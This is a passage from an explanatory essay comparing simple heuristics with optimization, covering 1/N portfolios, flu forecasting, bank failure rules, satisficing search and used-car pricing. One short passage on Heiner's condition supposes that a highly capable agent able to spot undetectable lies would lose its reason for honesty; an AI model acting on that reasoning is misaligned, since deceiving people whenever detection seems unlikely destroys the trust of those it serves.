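| US stocks grouped by size and value, plus four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

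The hindsight column shows what the formula would have earned using the whole period's averages from the start. It overstates what any investor could have achieved, because the weights were chosen to fit returns that had already happened, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. The other two columns can be compared fairly, and the equal split did better in all three cases. The optimized weights were often absurd. In the international data, the weight on the world index ranged from −80,009% to +256,461%.

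Although no model was consistently better than 1/N, one scored higher in four of the six data sets for which the draft reports figures. This model, which had the best Sharpe ratios in the draft, ignored expected returns, minimized variance and banned short-selling (selling borrowed assets). In at least three of those four data sets, its lead could have been chance.

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data plain optimization needs. Let S be the true Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and S₀ that of the equal split. If the investor knows the covariances exactly and has to estimate only the expected returns, optimizing pays once the number of months M satisfies

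M > N / (S² − S₀²).

For US stocks, they used S = 0.15 and S₀ = 0.12. M must then exceed 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months, with 25 assets and about 6,170 months with 50. These are close to the published estimates of 3,000 and 6,000 months, or roughly 250 and 500 years.

Those figures depend heavily on how far the equal split falls short of the ideal. If S is 0.40 and S₀ is 0.20, optimizing over 25 assets takes a little more than 200 months, even when the investor must also estimate the covariances. In one simulated market, where the equal split reached 98% of the ideal Sharpe ratio, it took 29,227 months.

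Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive, and How to Beat It*, explain why an equal split can fall so little short of the best portfolio. If a single factor, such as the market as a whole, drives all stocks and the rest of each stock's return is independent luck, an equal split over many stocks averages out the luck and leaves only the factor, which is the best portfolio available. In their simulations, the ideal annual Sharpe ratio was 0.5, and the equal split reached 0.41 with five assets, 0.49 with 50 and almost 0.50 with 100.

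### Is the optimizer at fault, or its inputs?

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute the poor results of optimized portfolios to their inputs. Tests like these estimate expected returns from short rolling samples, which often produce implausible forecasts. After a few bad years, the estimates can imply that stocks will lose money, and no sensible investor would feed that into an optimizer. With simple but plausible inputs, they found, optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. They made the case again in a paper of the same title (2025).

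They are right that a bad forecast isn't a fault of the formula. But a longer record has not reliably fixed the problem. DeMiguel and colleagues also let their models use all past months instead of only the last 120, and performance improved only slightly. When Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, changing the estimation window did not systematically beat 1/N either. Inputs that come from judgment are harder to test because the result depends on who is judging.

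*Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) recounts another objection, that the design of DeMiguel and colleagues' comparison put mean-variance optimization at an inherent disadvantage. When critics had the optimizer aim only for the same expected return as the equal split (1/N), it outperformed 1/N on most of the same data sets. An investor with a modest target has less reason to take the extreme positions that errors make attractive.

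Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that even modest forecasting ability makes optimization worthwhile after trading costs, and that a skilled investor gains from considering more assets. For an investor who has only past returns, more assets mostly add estimation error. The two results are compatible, and much of the dispute is about whether investors have such skill. DeMiguel and colleagues proposed 1/N as a benchmark for more sophisticated rules, not as a recommendation.

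### Mixing the two

Yuan and Zhou combined the equal split with optimized portfolios, setting the proportions with a formula that accounts for estimation error. Each estimate used 30 years of monthly US data, and the test ran from 2003 to early 2022. The table shows yearly Sharpe ratios. The minimum-variance portfolio is the one with the lowest estimated risk, whatever its expected return.

| Number of assets | Equal split | Mean-variance | Minimum-variance | Equal split plus minimum-variance |
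|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With up to 20 assets, even plain optimization beat the equal split. With 50 or more, optimization did much worse, and the mixture roughly matched the equal split. The mixture's advantage also depended on the long record and did not appear with shorter estimation windows.

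When there are more assets than months of data, Yuan and Zhou add outside information. From 1997 to 2020, an equal split of all stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.52. Combining it with portfolios that machine-learning programs had built from company characteristics raised the ratio to between 0.85 and 1.26. They caution that such profits may not last. A strategy picked for its past record is also subject to the optimizer's curse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) gives the best-performing investment strategy in historical data as an example where ordinary estimates are biased, and develops confidence intervals that account for the selection.

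Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly assumes that plain optimization is weak and tries to repair it. *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty* (Vanderveken, Lassance and Vrins, 2025) calculates how many assets to optimize over, since each one adds an opportunity but also more numbers to estimate. *On Reference-Regulated Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) measures how much estimation error reduces performance when there are many assets. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) studies a version of optimization that guards against errors in the estimated distribution of returns. None of this work has produced a rule that beats 1/N everywhere. Optimizers tend to win when there are few assets, long records or good outside information, while 1/N is very hard to beat when an investor has many similar assets and only their past returns.

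### Optimizers that allow for their own errors

The 1/N rule can be the answer to an optimization problem. A robust optimizer assumes that its estimates may be wrong by up to some amount, and chooses the portfolio that does best in the worst case. According to *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026), a 2012 proof shows that as this amount grows without limit, the robust portfolio approaches an equal split. Tallying was similarly the extreme case of a regression with a very strong prior. An investor who splits her money equally therefore acts like an optimizer who doesn't trust her estimates at all, and one who trusts them a little may do better.

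It is hard to know how much to trust the estimates. Several of the 14 models that did not consistently beat 1/N were designed to handle estimation error. One of them, the Bayes-Stein model, moved its estimated returns 31% to 66% of the way towards a common value, but its portfolios were still too close to the plain optimizer's.

Banning short-selling is a cruder correction. It can only lower the value of the best portfolio available, yet it usually improved results in the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues because it removed many of the extreme positions that estimation errors had made look attractive. In their simulations, the ban helped plain optimization when records were short but hurt it when they were long. A prohibition can therefore protect an agent from its own poor estimates, but the portfolio results don't show that agents overestimate the gains from lying or cheating.

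Designers of AI agents have begun to build in this kind of caution. *MemTrial* (2026) describes a language-model portfolio manager that must decide how much to rely on its memory of past experiences. It tests whether the values it assigns to those experiences have predicted results on new data, and it pulls its decisions towards a conservative reference portfolio. This agent is still an optimizer, but it doesn't take its own estimates at face value, and the success of 1/N is evidence against optimizers that do.

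Estimation error can make plain optimization trail an equal split even in a perfectly stable market. DeMiguel and colleagues simulated a market in which the odds never changed, and with 25 assets, optimization still trailed after 500 years of data. So although Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty*, cite the 1/N study as a case of equal weighting in an unstable environment, the stock market, the result doesn't require instability.

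## What happens when the environment keeps changing?

An investor with poor estimates of a stable market can improve them by waiting for more data. When the environment keeps changing, older data go out of date, so using more of them reduces the variance of the estimates but can add bias.

Say weekly sales at the hardware shop rise by *d* items every week, and each week's figure also scatters around the current level with a standard deviation of σ. The owner estimates the current level by averaging the last *n* weeks. Averaging cuts the variance to σ²/n. But the weeks in her average are (n − 1)/2 weeks old on average, so her estimate lags behind by d(n − 1)/2. Squaring the lag and adding it to the variance gives

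expected squared error = σ²/n + d²(n − 1)²/4.

With σ at 10, the errors are:

| Weeks averaged | Sales rise by 1 a week | Sales rise by 10 a week | Sales rise by 20 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| 2 | 50 | **75** | 150 |
| 3 | 34 | 133 | 433 |
| 6 | **23** | 642 | 2,517 |
| 10 | 30 | 2,035 | 8,110 |

The best number of weeks to average is 6 when sales rise by 1 a week, 2 when they rise by 10, and 1 when they rise by 20. The latest figure alone beats any longer average once the weekly rise, *d*, exceeds √2 × σ, or about 14 here.

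The change that matters is the change between one observation and the next, so an environment that changes too fast for an agent with weekly figures may be nearly stable for one with hourly figures. If the owner got ten equally noisy readings a week, a rise of 10 a week would be only 1 per reading. She could then average six readings and cut the error from 75 to about 23.

The latest figure is also the best choice only among averages. An owner who fits a straight line to the last ten weeks of figures has an expected squared error of about 35 however steep the rise is, because the line accounts for the trend. But if the trend suddenly reverses, her line keeps rising for a while. Fast change therefore favors the latest figure mainly when nobody can predict the direction of the change.

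### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the next year's data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. The program was also faster than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which published each week's figure only on the following Friday.

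In 2009 Google Flu Trends missed the outbreak of swine flu, which spread in summer. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated doctor visits for flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more updates, Google shut the program down in 2015.

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared all of Google Flu Trends' estimates from March 2007 to August 2015 with a rule that uses only one number, last week's share of flu visits, as its prediction for this week. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

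Those errors were calculated from final figures, which the CDC had revised after first publishing them. A forecaster at the time would have had only the first release. With the first-release figures, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. A regression that multiplied last week's figure by one estimated number and added another had an error of 0.24, slightly lower than the rule's.

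Google's program made errors partly because it had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter. It may also have erred because people who weren't ill searched for flu terms after seeing the news. Katsikopoulos and colleagues couldn't work out how much each problem contributed, because Google kept the algorithm secret.

### Simplicity or adaptability?

The econometrician Jennifer Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the rule did well because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity mattered little. The flu data support her. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried an equally simple rule that copies the figure from a year earlier, but its error was 0.73.

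Castle's argument is easiest to see when the environment shifts suddenly. Suppose the shop's daily sales vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, until a discount store opens down the road and typical sales drop to 70.

- An owner who forecasts 100 every day has an expected squared error of 100 before the opening. Afterwards it is 1,000 a day, until she notices and revises her forecast.
- An owner who forecasts yesterday's sales has an error of 200 on ordinary days, because yesterday's luck adds to today's. On the day of the opening it is 1,100, and the next day it is back to 200.

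The second owner's adaptability doubles her error when conditions are stable. A more complex method can try to combine adaptability with low error by averaging over long periods while nothing changes and discarding old data when something does.

Castle points to the M4 forecasting competition, which tested 61 methods on 100,000 time series. The winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a decades-old rule that gives recent observations more weight. Katsikopoulos and colleagues count the same competition as evidence for simple methods, and both sides can cite its hybrid winner. Machine-learning methods took the top places in the next competition, M5, which used Walmart's sales figures.

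A large model doesn't have to overfit either. Castle gives the example of a forecaster with 10,000 candidate variables and only 100 observations. If the forecaster uses a test that an irrelevant variable would pass by luck one time in 10,000, about one irrelevant variable will get through.

She also warns against using last week's figure as the forecast when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, the forecast will always be half the true number. A health minister also can't use such a rule to predict what closing the schools would do.

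Older evidence favors simple methods more clearly. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 97 comparisons in which complex forecasting models had 27% more error on average than simple ones. That review predates M4 and M5, so it can't show how the best current methods compare.

### Has this customer gone for good?

Companies that don't sell subscriptions have to guess which past customers will buy again. The retail managers' nine-month rule is a version of the hiatus heuristic, which uses only the time since the last purchase. The statistical model it beat in 2008, the Pareto/NBD model, also uses how often each customer has bought. It assumes that customers buy at random, each at their own steady rate, until they leave for good at some unknown point.

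Wübben and von Wangenheim ran that test on at least 2,330 customers per company. The nine-month cutoff came from managers at the airline and the clothing company.

| Company | Wrong about, using the managers' rule | Wrong about, using the statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 23% of customers | 27% of customers |
| Clothing company | 17% | 25% |
| Online CD retailer | tie | tie |

Katsikopoulos and colleagues report a later study of 60 data sets covering hospital admissions and terrorist attacks as well as purchases. The hiatus heuristic predicted more accurately than logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) and random forests (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees).

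But *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* found the opposite. The statistical models beat the heuristics at identifying active customers, picking out the best customers and predicting how many purchases each customer would make. Forecasts of the date of a customer's next purchase were too inaccurate to be of practical use.

Time since the last purchase is a strong cue, but these results don't show that a company should ignore everything else. The managers who supplied the cutoff knew their customers, so they had in effect already estimated it. A new company would have to find its own cutoff.

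### Which banks will fail?

A bank's capital is the amount it can lose before it becomes insolvent. The simpler way for regulators to compare capital with assets is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and so weights every asset equally, much as 1/N does. The more complicated risk-weighted ratio gives safer assets less weight. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If half of those assets are government bonds that the rules treat as riskless, and the rest count in full, its risk-weighted ratio is 8%.

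In a 2012 speech, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared the two ratios at about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the leverage ratios of these 37 banks were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than those of the survivors. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

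In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2021), Aikman, Galesic and colleagues repeated the comparison with 116 large banks, 42 of which failed. A leverage ratio below 4.15% correctly flagged 74% of the banks that failed and wrongly flagged 35% of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio produced a gap of about 22 points.

They also built a decision tree from four questions:

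1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, raise a red flag and stop.
2. Is the bank's stock market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, raise a red flag and stop.
3. Does it have less than $177 billion of wholesale funding (money from financial institutions and markets, which can leave quickly)? If so, give it a green flag and stop.
4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, raise a red flag. If not, give it a green one.

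The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue, fails the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. A regression would have let its other figures, which looked healthy, offset the low ratio. But the tree gives a green flag to the American bank Wachovia, which failed partly because of its subprime mortgages, because none of the questions covers them. The tree caught 82% of the failures and wrongly gave half the survivors a red flag. When Aikman and colleagues fitted trees and logistic regressions to some of the banks and tested them on the rest, the two methods did about equally well.

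This evidence supports simple rules less than it seems to. The risk-weighted ratios came from an early set of rules with only a few categories of risk. Aikman and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the later rules, which let banks use their own risk models and can require millions of calculations. All the large banks also went through the same crisis, so the data are closer to one independent test than to 116.

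The ranking reverses among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, where Haldane and Madouros found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work. But even for these banks, a model with many indicators needed a lot of data. When they fitted it to 100 banks, it predicted other banks' failures worse than any single indicator did, and worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. Only about 5% of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 would contain about five failures. With 1,000 banks, the model predicted failures better than assuming equal risk did, but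 still worse than a single measure of liquidity.

Their other explanation is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to manipulate it. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found a pattern consistent with this among 76 large banks. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America, where regulators already limited leverage, while the leverage ratio was better elsewhere, where they regulated only the risk-weighted ratio. Regional differences in the banks' risks could also explain this pattern.

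The rule itself can therefore change the environment. Aikman and colleagues reply that banks try to get around complex rules too, and that regulators find this harder to spot. Grill, Lang and Smith conclude in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk Taking and Bank Stability* that a minimum leverage ratio does lead banks near the limit to take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than makes up for it.

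Buckmann and colleagues recommend using several simple measures together. They combined the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding, and flagged any bank that fell short on at least one. This did no better than leverage alone when the aim was to catch fewer than 80% of failures, but it gave fewer false alarms when the aim was to catch more. The higher range matters because missing a failing bank costs far more than investigating a sound one.

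### When an extra option does harm

An agent in a changing environment also has to decide how many responses to allow itself. The economist Ronald Heiner argued in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983) that agents who often misjudge when to use an option can be better off without it. Standard theory, by contrast, holds that an extra option can't hurt, because the agent can always decline it.

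Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out Heiner's condition. Let π be the probability that the moment is right for an action. The agent takes the action with probability *r* when the moment is right and with probability *w* when it is wrong. It gains *g* in the first case and loses ℓ in the second. The action is worth allowing if πrg − (1 − π)wℓ > 0, which rearranges to

r/w > [(1 − π)/π] × (ℓ/g).

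The left side measures how reliably the agent tells right moments from wrong ones. The right side is the minimum reliability the action requires, which is higher when the right moment is rare or mistakes cause large losses.

For example, the shop owner can place a rush order for generators when she thinks a big storm is coming. Big storms come in one week out of ten. The order earns $900 if a storm comes and loses $300 if it doesn't, so the right side is 9 × 1/3 = 3. If she orders before 80% of storms and in 20% of other weeks, her ratio is 4, and the option earns her $18 a week on average. Then the weather becomes more erratic, and she orders before only 60% of storms and in 30% of other weeks. Her ratio falls to 2, and the option costs her $27 a week on average. She would do better with a rule against rush orders, even though it means missing some profitable ones.

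Heiner concluded that uncertainty makes behavior more predictable, because agents who can't trust their own judgment restrict themselves to a few actions. Langlois added that a perfectly stable environment also produces rigid behavior, so flexibility is most useful between these extremes. But agents follow different rules at each extreme. Suppose an agent earns 3 if it matches its action to the situation and 0 if it doesn't, but can also choose a general-purpose action that always earns 2. If the situation never changes, the agent should repeat the matching action. If the situation varies, it should try to match as long as it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. Below that, it should always take the general-purpose action.

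A maximizer who knew all five quantities would also drop the rush orders, so Heiner's condition is a calculation about which options to keep. It is hard to apply in a changing environment, where it matters most, because π, *r* and *w* are likely to change too.

The condition can also support some norms. A trader who can't tell when a lie will go undetected may earn more by never lying. But this reason for honesty weakens as the trader gets better at spotting safe opportunities to lie, so it gives no assurance that a highly capable agent will be honest.

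### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined situations, while simple heuristics do better when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, call it the unstable-world principle. They give chess, Go and face recognition as examples of AI's success, and policing, sports and business as areas that favor heuristics. They also cite William Sherden's 1998 book on economic forecasting, which reported that economists predicted government spending, which is very stable, better than simple rules did. Simple rules did better on interest rates, which are volatile, and the two did about equally well on economic growth.

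One of their examples, a tallying rule for US presidential elections, has since failed. The historian Allan Lichtman had fixed the rule by 1984, and they credit it with correctly predicting every election from then until they wrote. In 2024, Lichtman used it to predict a win for Kamala Harris, who lost.

There is also less evidence from unstable environments than either side's confidence suggests. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* points out that most contests between human experts and algorithms took place in stable environments with a reasonable amount of data. The algorithms usually won or tied, but many were simple formulas.

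The principle of using crude rules in unstable environments doesn't distinguish how fast an environment changes from how predictable the change is. The two are separate in the shop's sales figures. A model that includes trends can easily predict a steep but steady trend, so calling such an environment unstable would wrongly suggest using a crude rule.

For current AI, the useful contrast is between methods that rely on outdated evidence and methods that don't, and either kind can be complex. Google Flu Trends relied on search patterns its engineers had fixed in advance. An AI agent that can look up this morning's figures depends less on old data, and it can use a simple rule itself where one works.

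Neth and Gigerenzer assign statistics to risk and heuristics to uncertainty, but the two-number regression that did well on flu doesn't fit neatly into that division. The table lists more specific features, which can conflict, as when an agent has millions of records from before a sudden shift and only three from after it. The table applies to rules that help an agent decide well, so it can't show whether following norms is beneficial.

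| Feature of the environment | Favors a simple rule | Favors optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant records | Few for each number to estimate | Many for each number to estimate |
| Speed of change | Fast compared with the supply of new data | Slow compared with the supply of new data |
| Type of change | Sudden and unforeseeable | Trends, seasons or growth that a model can include |
| Possible outcomes | Impossible to list | Known, as in chess |
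| Options | Many similar ones, with noisy estimates | Few, with clear differences |
| Cues | One dominates, or several overlap | Each adds separate information |
| Telling when an exception pays | Unreliable | Reliable |

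## When is stopping at good enough better than looking for the best?

The agents discussed so far mostly chose among options they already had. Often an agent has to find its options first, and each one takes time or money to find. Stopping early saves some of that time or money, an advantage that doesn't depend on prediction errors.

Suppose the owner of the hardware shop is selling her old delivery van. An offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000, and getting each offer costs her $200 in advertising and lost time. She can wait as long as she likes. What is the lowest offer she should accept?

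It is easiest to count in units of $10,000, so that offers lie between 0 and 1 and each look costs c = 0.02. Say she has an offer of *r*. The next offer will beat it with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it will be better by (1 − r)/2 on average. One more look therefore gains her (1 − r)²/2 on average, and she should keep looking as long as that is more than *c*. The lowest offer she should accept is the one at which the two are equal:

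(1 − r)²/2 = c.

With c = 0.02, (1 − r)² is 0.04 and *r* is 0.8, so she should take the first offer of at least $8,000. Economists call this minimum her reservation price. Simon's house seller lowered hers as the last day approached, but the van owner's stays the same because she has no deadline and faces the same prospects after every refusal.

A seller with standard *r* sees 1/(1 − r) offers on average and sells for (1 + r)/2 on average, which leaves her with

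(1 + r)/2 − c/(1 − r).

At r = 0.8, that is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, or $8,000. A seller who collects *n* offers and then takes the best is left with n/(n + 1) − cn.

| Rule | Offers seen, on average | Sale price, on average | Left after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 1 | $5,000 | $4,800 |
| Take the first offer of $6,000 or more | 2.5 | $8,000 | $7,500 |
| Take the first offer of $8,000 or more | 5 | $9,000 | **$8,000** |
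| Take the first offer of $9,500 or more | 20 | $9,750 | $5,750 |
| Collect 6 offers, take the best | 6 | $8,571 | $7,371 |
| Collect 20 offers, take the best | 20 | $9,524 | $5,524 |

Collecting 20 offers gets a high price for the van, but the search costs $4,000. If she has to fix the number of offers beforehand, six is best, but she still ends up with less than a satisficer whose standard is $2,000 too low. Fixing the number does worse because she keeps paying for offers after a very good one has come in.

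She also loses money if she sets the wrong standard, and setting it too high is the worse mistake. A standard $2,000 below the ideal loses her $500, while one $1,500 above it loses her $2,250.

The result also depends on the cost of searching. If each offer cost $2 instead of $200, her standard should rise to $9,800. As searching gets cheaper, her standard should move closer to the best possible offer.

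### Is she just a maximizer who counts the cost?

The $8,000 in this example came from calculating the best possible rule, so a maximizer who includes search costs will follow it too. Artinger and colleagues note that when researchers derive the optimal way to search under known odds, they often arrive at a satisficing rule.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to know the odds. Suppose an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, can only rank them against each other, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To maximize the chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should interview the first 37% without hiring anyone, then hire the next candidate who beats them all. An employer who would be happy with a very good candidate should be ready to hire sooner.

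Simon and Gigerenzer reply, as with the house seller and the used-car buyer, that real searchers rarely know the odds. Artinger and colleagues add an objection from the economist John Conlisk. If working out when to stop also takes effort, a maximizer has to work out how much effort to spend on that calculation, then how much to spend on working that out, and so on indefinitely.

The regress matters less in practice than in principle, because the owner doesn't need an exact answer. Any standard from $6,000 to $9,000 leaves her with at least $7,500, which is 94% of the maximum. This is another flat maximum, like the one Dawes found for the weights in a prediction formula. It supports satisficing more than maximizing, because a rough guess at the standard gets her most of what she would get by calculating it.

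### Adjusting the standard

A rough guess fails if it misjudges the whole range of offers. If buyers lose interest in old vans and offers now range only from $0 to $7,000, an owner who insists on $8,000 will never sell. Simon's remedy was to adjust the standard with experience. The next table shows the results for two owners who start at $8,000 and cut their standard by $1,000 after a set number of refused offers.

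| Owner | Left if offers reach $10,000 | Left if offers reach only $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never lowers her standard | $8,000 | Never sells |
| Lowers it after every 5 refusals | $7,925 | $3,170 |
| Lowers it after every 2 refusals | $7,730 | $4,290 |
| Knows the market and calculates | $8,000 | $5,330 |

Adjusting her standard does little harm when her first guess was right and protects her when it was wrong. She still does much worse than if she knew the market, because she pays for a string of useless offers before she lowers her standard.

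She also has to decide how patient to be. Lowering her standard quickly works better in the poor market and worse in the good one, so the right speed depends on how likely each market is, which she doesn't know. Learning from experience therefore replaces one unknown number with another, though mistakes about the speed do less harm here. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that few models of satisficing under uncertainty explain how agents set or adjust their standards.

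Taxi drivers show why predictability matters. If some days are reliably busier than others, a driver who goes home after earning a fixed sum quits early on the days when driving pays best. But Artinger and colleagues found in an earlier study that drivers' hourly earnings were barely predictable. Most drivers behaved as if they stopped after a fixed number of hours or a fixed income, and a driver who can't tell whether the next hour will be good loses little by doing so.

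People also seem to satisfice when they know all the rules but the calculation is too long. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) examines hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players. The moves fitted the predictions of a satisficing model and contradicted those of maximization. This doesn't show that the players chose well.

### How dealers price used cars

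The best field evidence on adjustable standards comes from German car dealers. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, followed two BMW models on a large sales website for 15 months from December 2010. They traced the prices of 16,356 cars at 628 dealers, and concluded that 97% of the dealers used an aspiration-level rule:

- 51% held the price for a fixed time, 24 days on average, then cut it, and repeated this until the car sold.
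- 27% did the same but waited less time before each new cut, for example 47 days, then 40, then 37.
- 19% set one price and never changed it.

The 97% includes the last group of dealers, who may have had a standard but didn't adjust it. Only 78% followed the full procedure.

While shopping for a car, one of the researchers noticed that two nearly identical BMWs at the same dealership differed in price by more than 10%. The rule explains the difference if one car had been on the lot long enough for a price cut and the other hadn't. About 14% of the cars had a twin at the same dealer on the same day with a different price.

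In interviews with 55 dealers, 88% reported reviewing prices at fixed intervals. Dealers also seemed to adapt to local conditions. They held a price for about 3% less time for each additional competitor in the region, which makes sense if more competitors give them more information about what a car will sell for. But the number of competitors, population density and local income together explained only about 3% of the variation in how long dealers held a price, so most of the differences between dealers had other causes.

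Artinger and Gigerenzer estimated an average profit of 18% per car for the dealers' rule and 7% for random pricing, a strategy from a 1980 model by the economist Hal Varian. In that model, some buyers always find the cheapest offer and others don't, and each seller's best response is to pick prices at random within a range, so that buyers can't learn which seller is cheapest.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The dealers' figure is based on the assumption that each car sold at its last advertised price. The figure for random pricing comes from a formula that divides the customers among all the sellers of matching cars, so some of the gap may come from the different ways the two figures were calculated. More importantly, random pricing is the solution to a simplified model, and few dealers would consider it. A more realistic alternative is dynamic pricing software, which keeps re-estimating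 demand and recalculating the price. Artinger and Gigerenzer leave that comparison to future research.

Varian's model still correctly predicted that the market's average price and spread of prices would rise with the number of matching cars on offer, although the dealers weren't pricing at random. So a market can look as if its sellers are following an equilibrium strategy when almost none of them are.

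### Do people who want the best do better?

Psychologists have also studied whether some people habitually look for the best, and how life turns out for them. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, gave a questionnaire to 1,747 people, including students, nurses, travellers at a train station and people waiting for jury duty. Its 13 statements covered high standards ("I never settle for second best"), searching (flicking through television channels while watching a program) and trouble with choosing (finding it hard to shop for a friend). People who agreed more strongly with the statements tended to be less happy, less optimistic and more prone to regret and depression.

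These "maximizers" differ somewhat from the maximizers of economic theory. Someone who insists on seeing every van on the market, whatever the search costs, fails to maximize her gain net of that cost.

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) recruited 548 students at 11 American colleges in the autumn of their final year and followed them as they looked for jobs. The study examined both how well the students did and how they felt.

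| | Higher half on the maximizing scale | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Applications planned (median, outside the top 15 universities) | 20 | 10 |
| Starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted (out of 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |

The maximizers' salaries were 20% higher. The link between maximizing and pay remained when the researchers controlled for grades, university rank and field of study, and the number of interviews or job offers didn't explain it. Yet the maximizers were less satisfied and felt more stressed and worried throughout the search.

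These students resemble the van owner who holds out for $9,500, since they got a better price but went through more to get it. Whether they came out ahead depends on how someone weighs $7,430 a year against a worse few months and half a point of satisfaction, and no formula can decide that. The benefit of a higher starting salary can also last for years, while Iyengar and colleagues measured satisfaction before the students started work. Because much of the downside was worry and regret, the result is weak evidence about whether engineers should design an AI to satisfice.

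The salary analysis covered fewer than 130 of the 548 students, because many dropped out of the study or had not yet accepted a job. Maximizers also felt worse in the first survey, when they were just starting to look for jobs, so some of their unhappiness may have come from temperament. Iyengar and colleagues argue that temperament doesn't fully explain it, because fantasizing about other jobs and wishing for more options still predicted dissatisfaction after they controlled for students' initial mood.

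### What the questionnaire measures

The main criticism, made by Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, is that many of the scale's statements have little to do with seeking the best option. A person who finds it hard to shop for a friend may just be indecisive, and it would be no surprise if indecisive people were less happy. Diab and colleagues wrote a new scale that concentrated on high standards. People who scored high on it still reported more regret, but they were no less satisfied with their lives.

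Other researchers then developed their own scales. In *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, Cheek and Schwartz (2016) counted 11, including the first, which Schwartz had helped to create. They accept much of the criticism and now define maximizing as the goal of choosing the best, pursued by searching through alternatives. They treat difficulty in deciding as a possible cause or result of maximizing instead of a part of it.

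The link between maximizing and wellbeing depends on which part of maximizing is measured. In data from more than 5,000 people that Cheek and Schwartz describe, high standards had no link with depression, happiness or life satisfaction. People who had more difficulty deciding were worse off on several measures. One study linked searching to lower life satisfaction, but another found no link with happiness. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022) still treat maximizers' lower wellbeing as an established finding in *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*. They combined 683 results from 108 papers, covering 47,245 people, to find out what strengthens or weakens the link.

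The study of job-seekers came before most of this work and averaged 11 of the original statements into a single score, so it can't show whether the same habit led to both the higher pay and the lower satisfaction. High standards may have raised salaries while indecision lowered satisfaction. If so, a student could have had the higher pay without being less satisfied.

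## Can an agent gain against rivals by not maximizing its own payoff?

As concluded earlier, ruling out some actions can't improve an agent's best result as long as everyone else behaves as before. But if a rival knows about the restriction and backs off, the agent can gain from it. The people who made offers for the van didn't need to know whether its owner was patient or hasty, but a business rival may need to know this about a competitor.

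Suppose two quarries supply a town with gravel. Each decides how much to dig, and the price per ton settles at

price = 14 − total output,

with output in thousands of tons. Digging costs $2 a ton. A quarry that produces q₁ while its rival produces q₂ earns a profit, in thousands of dollars, of

(12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

The first quarry's profit is highest when q₁ = 6 − q₂/2. If both quarries maximize profit, each produces 4 and earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Economists call a market of this kind, where two firms choose quantities, a Cournot duopoly.

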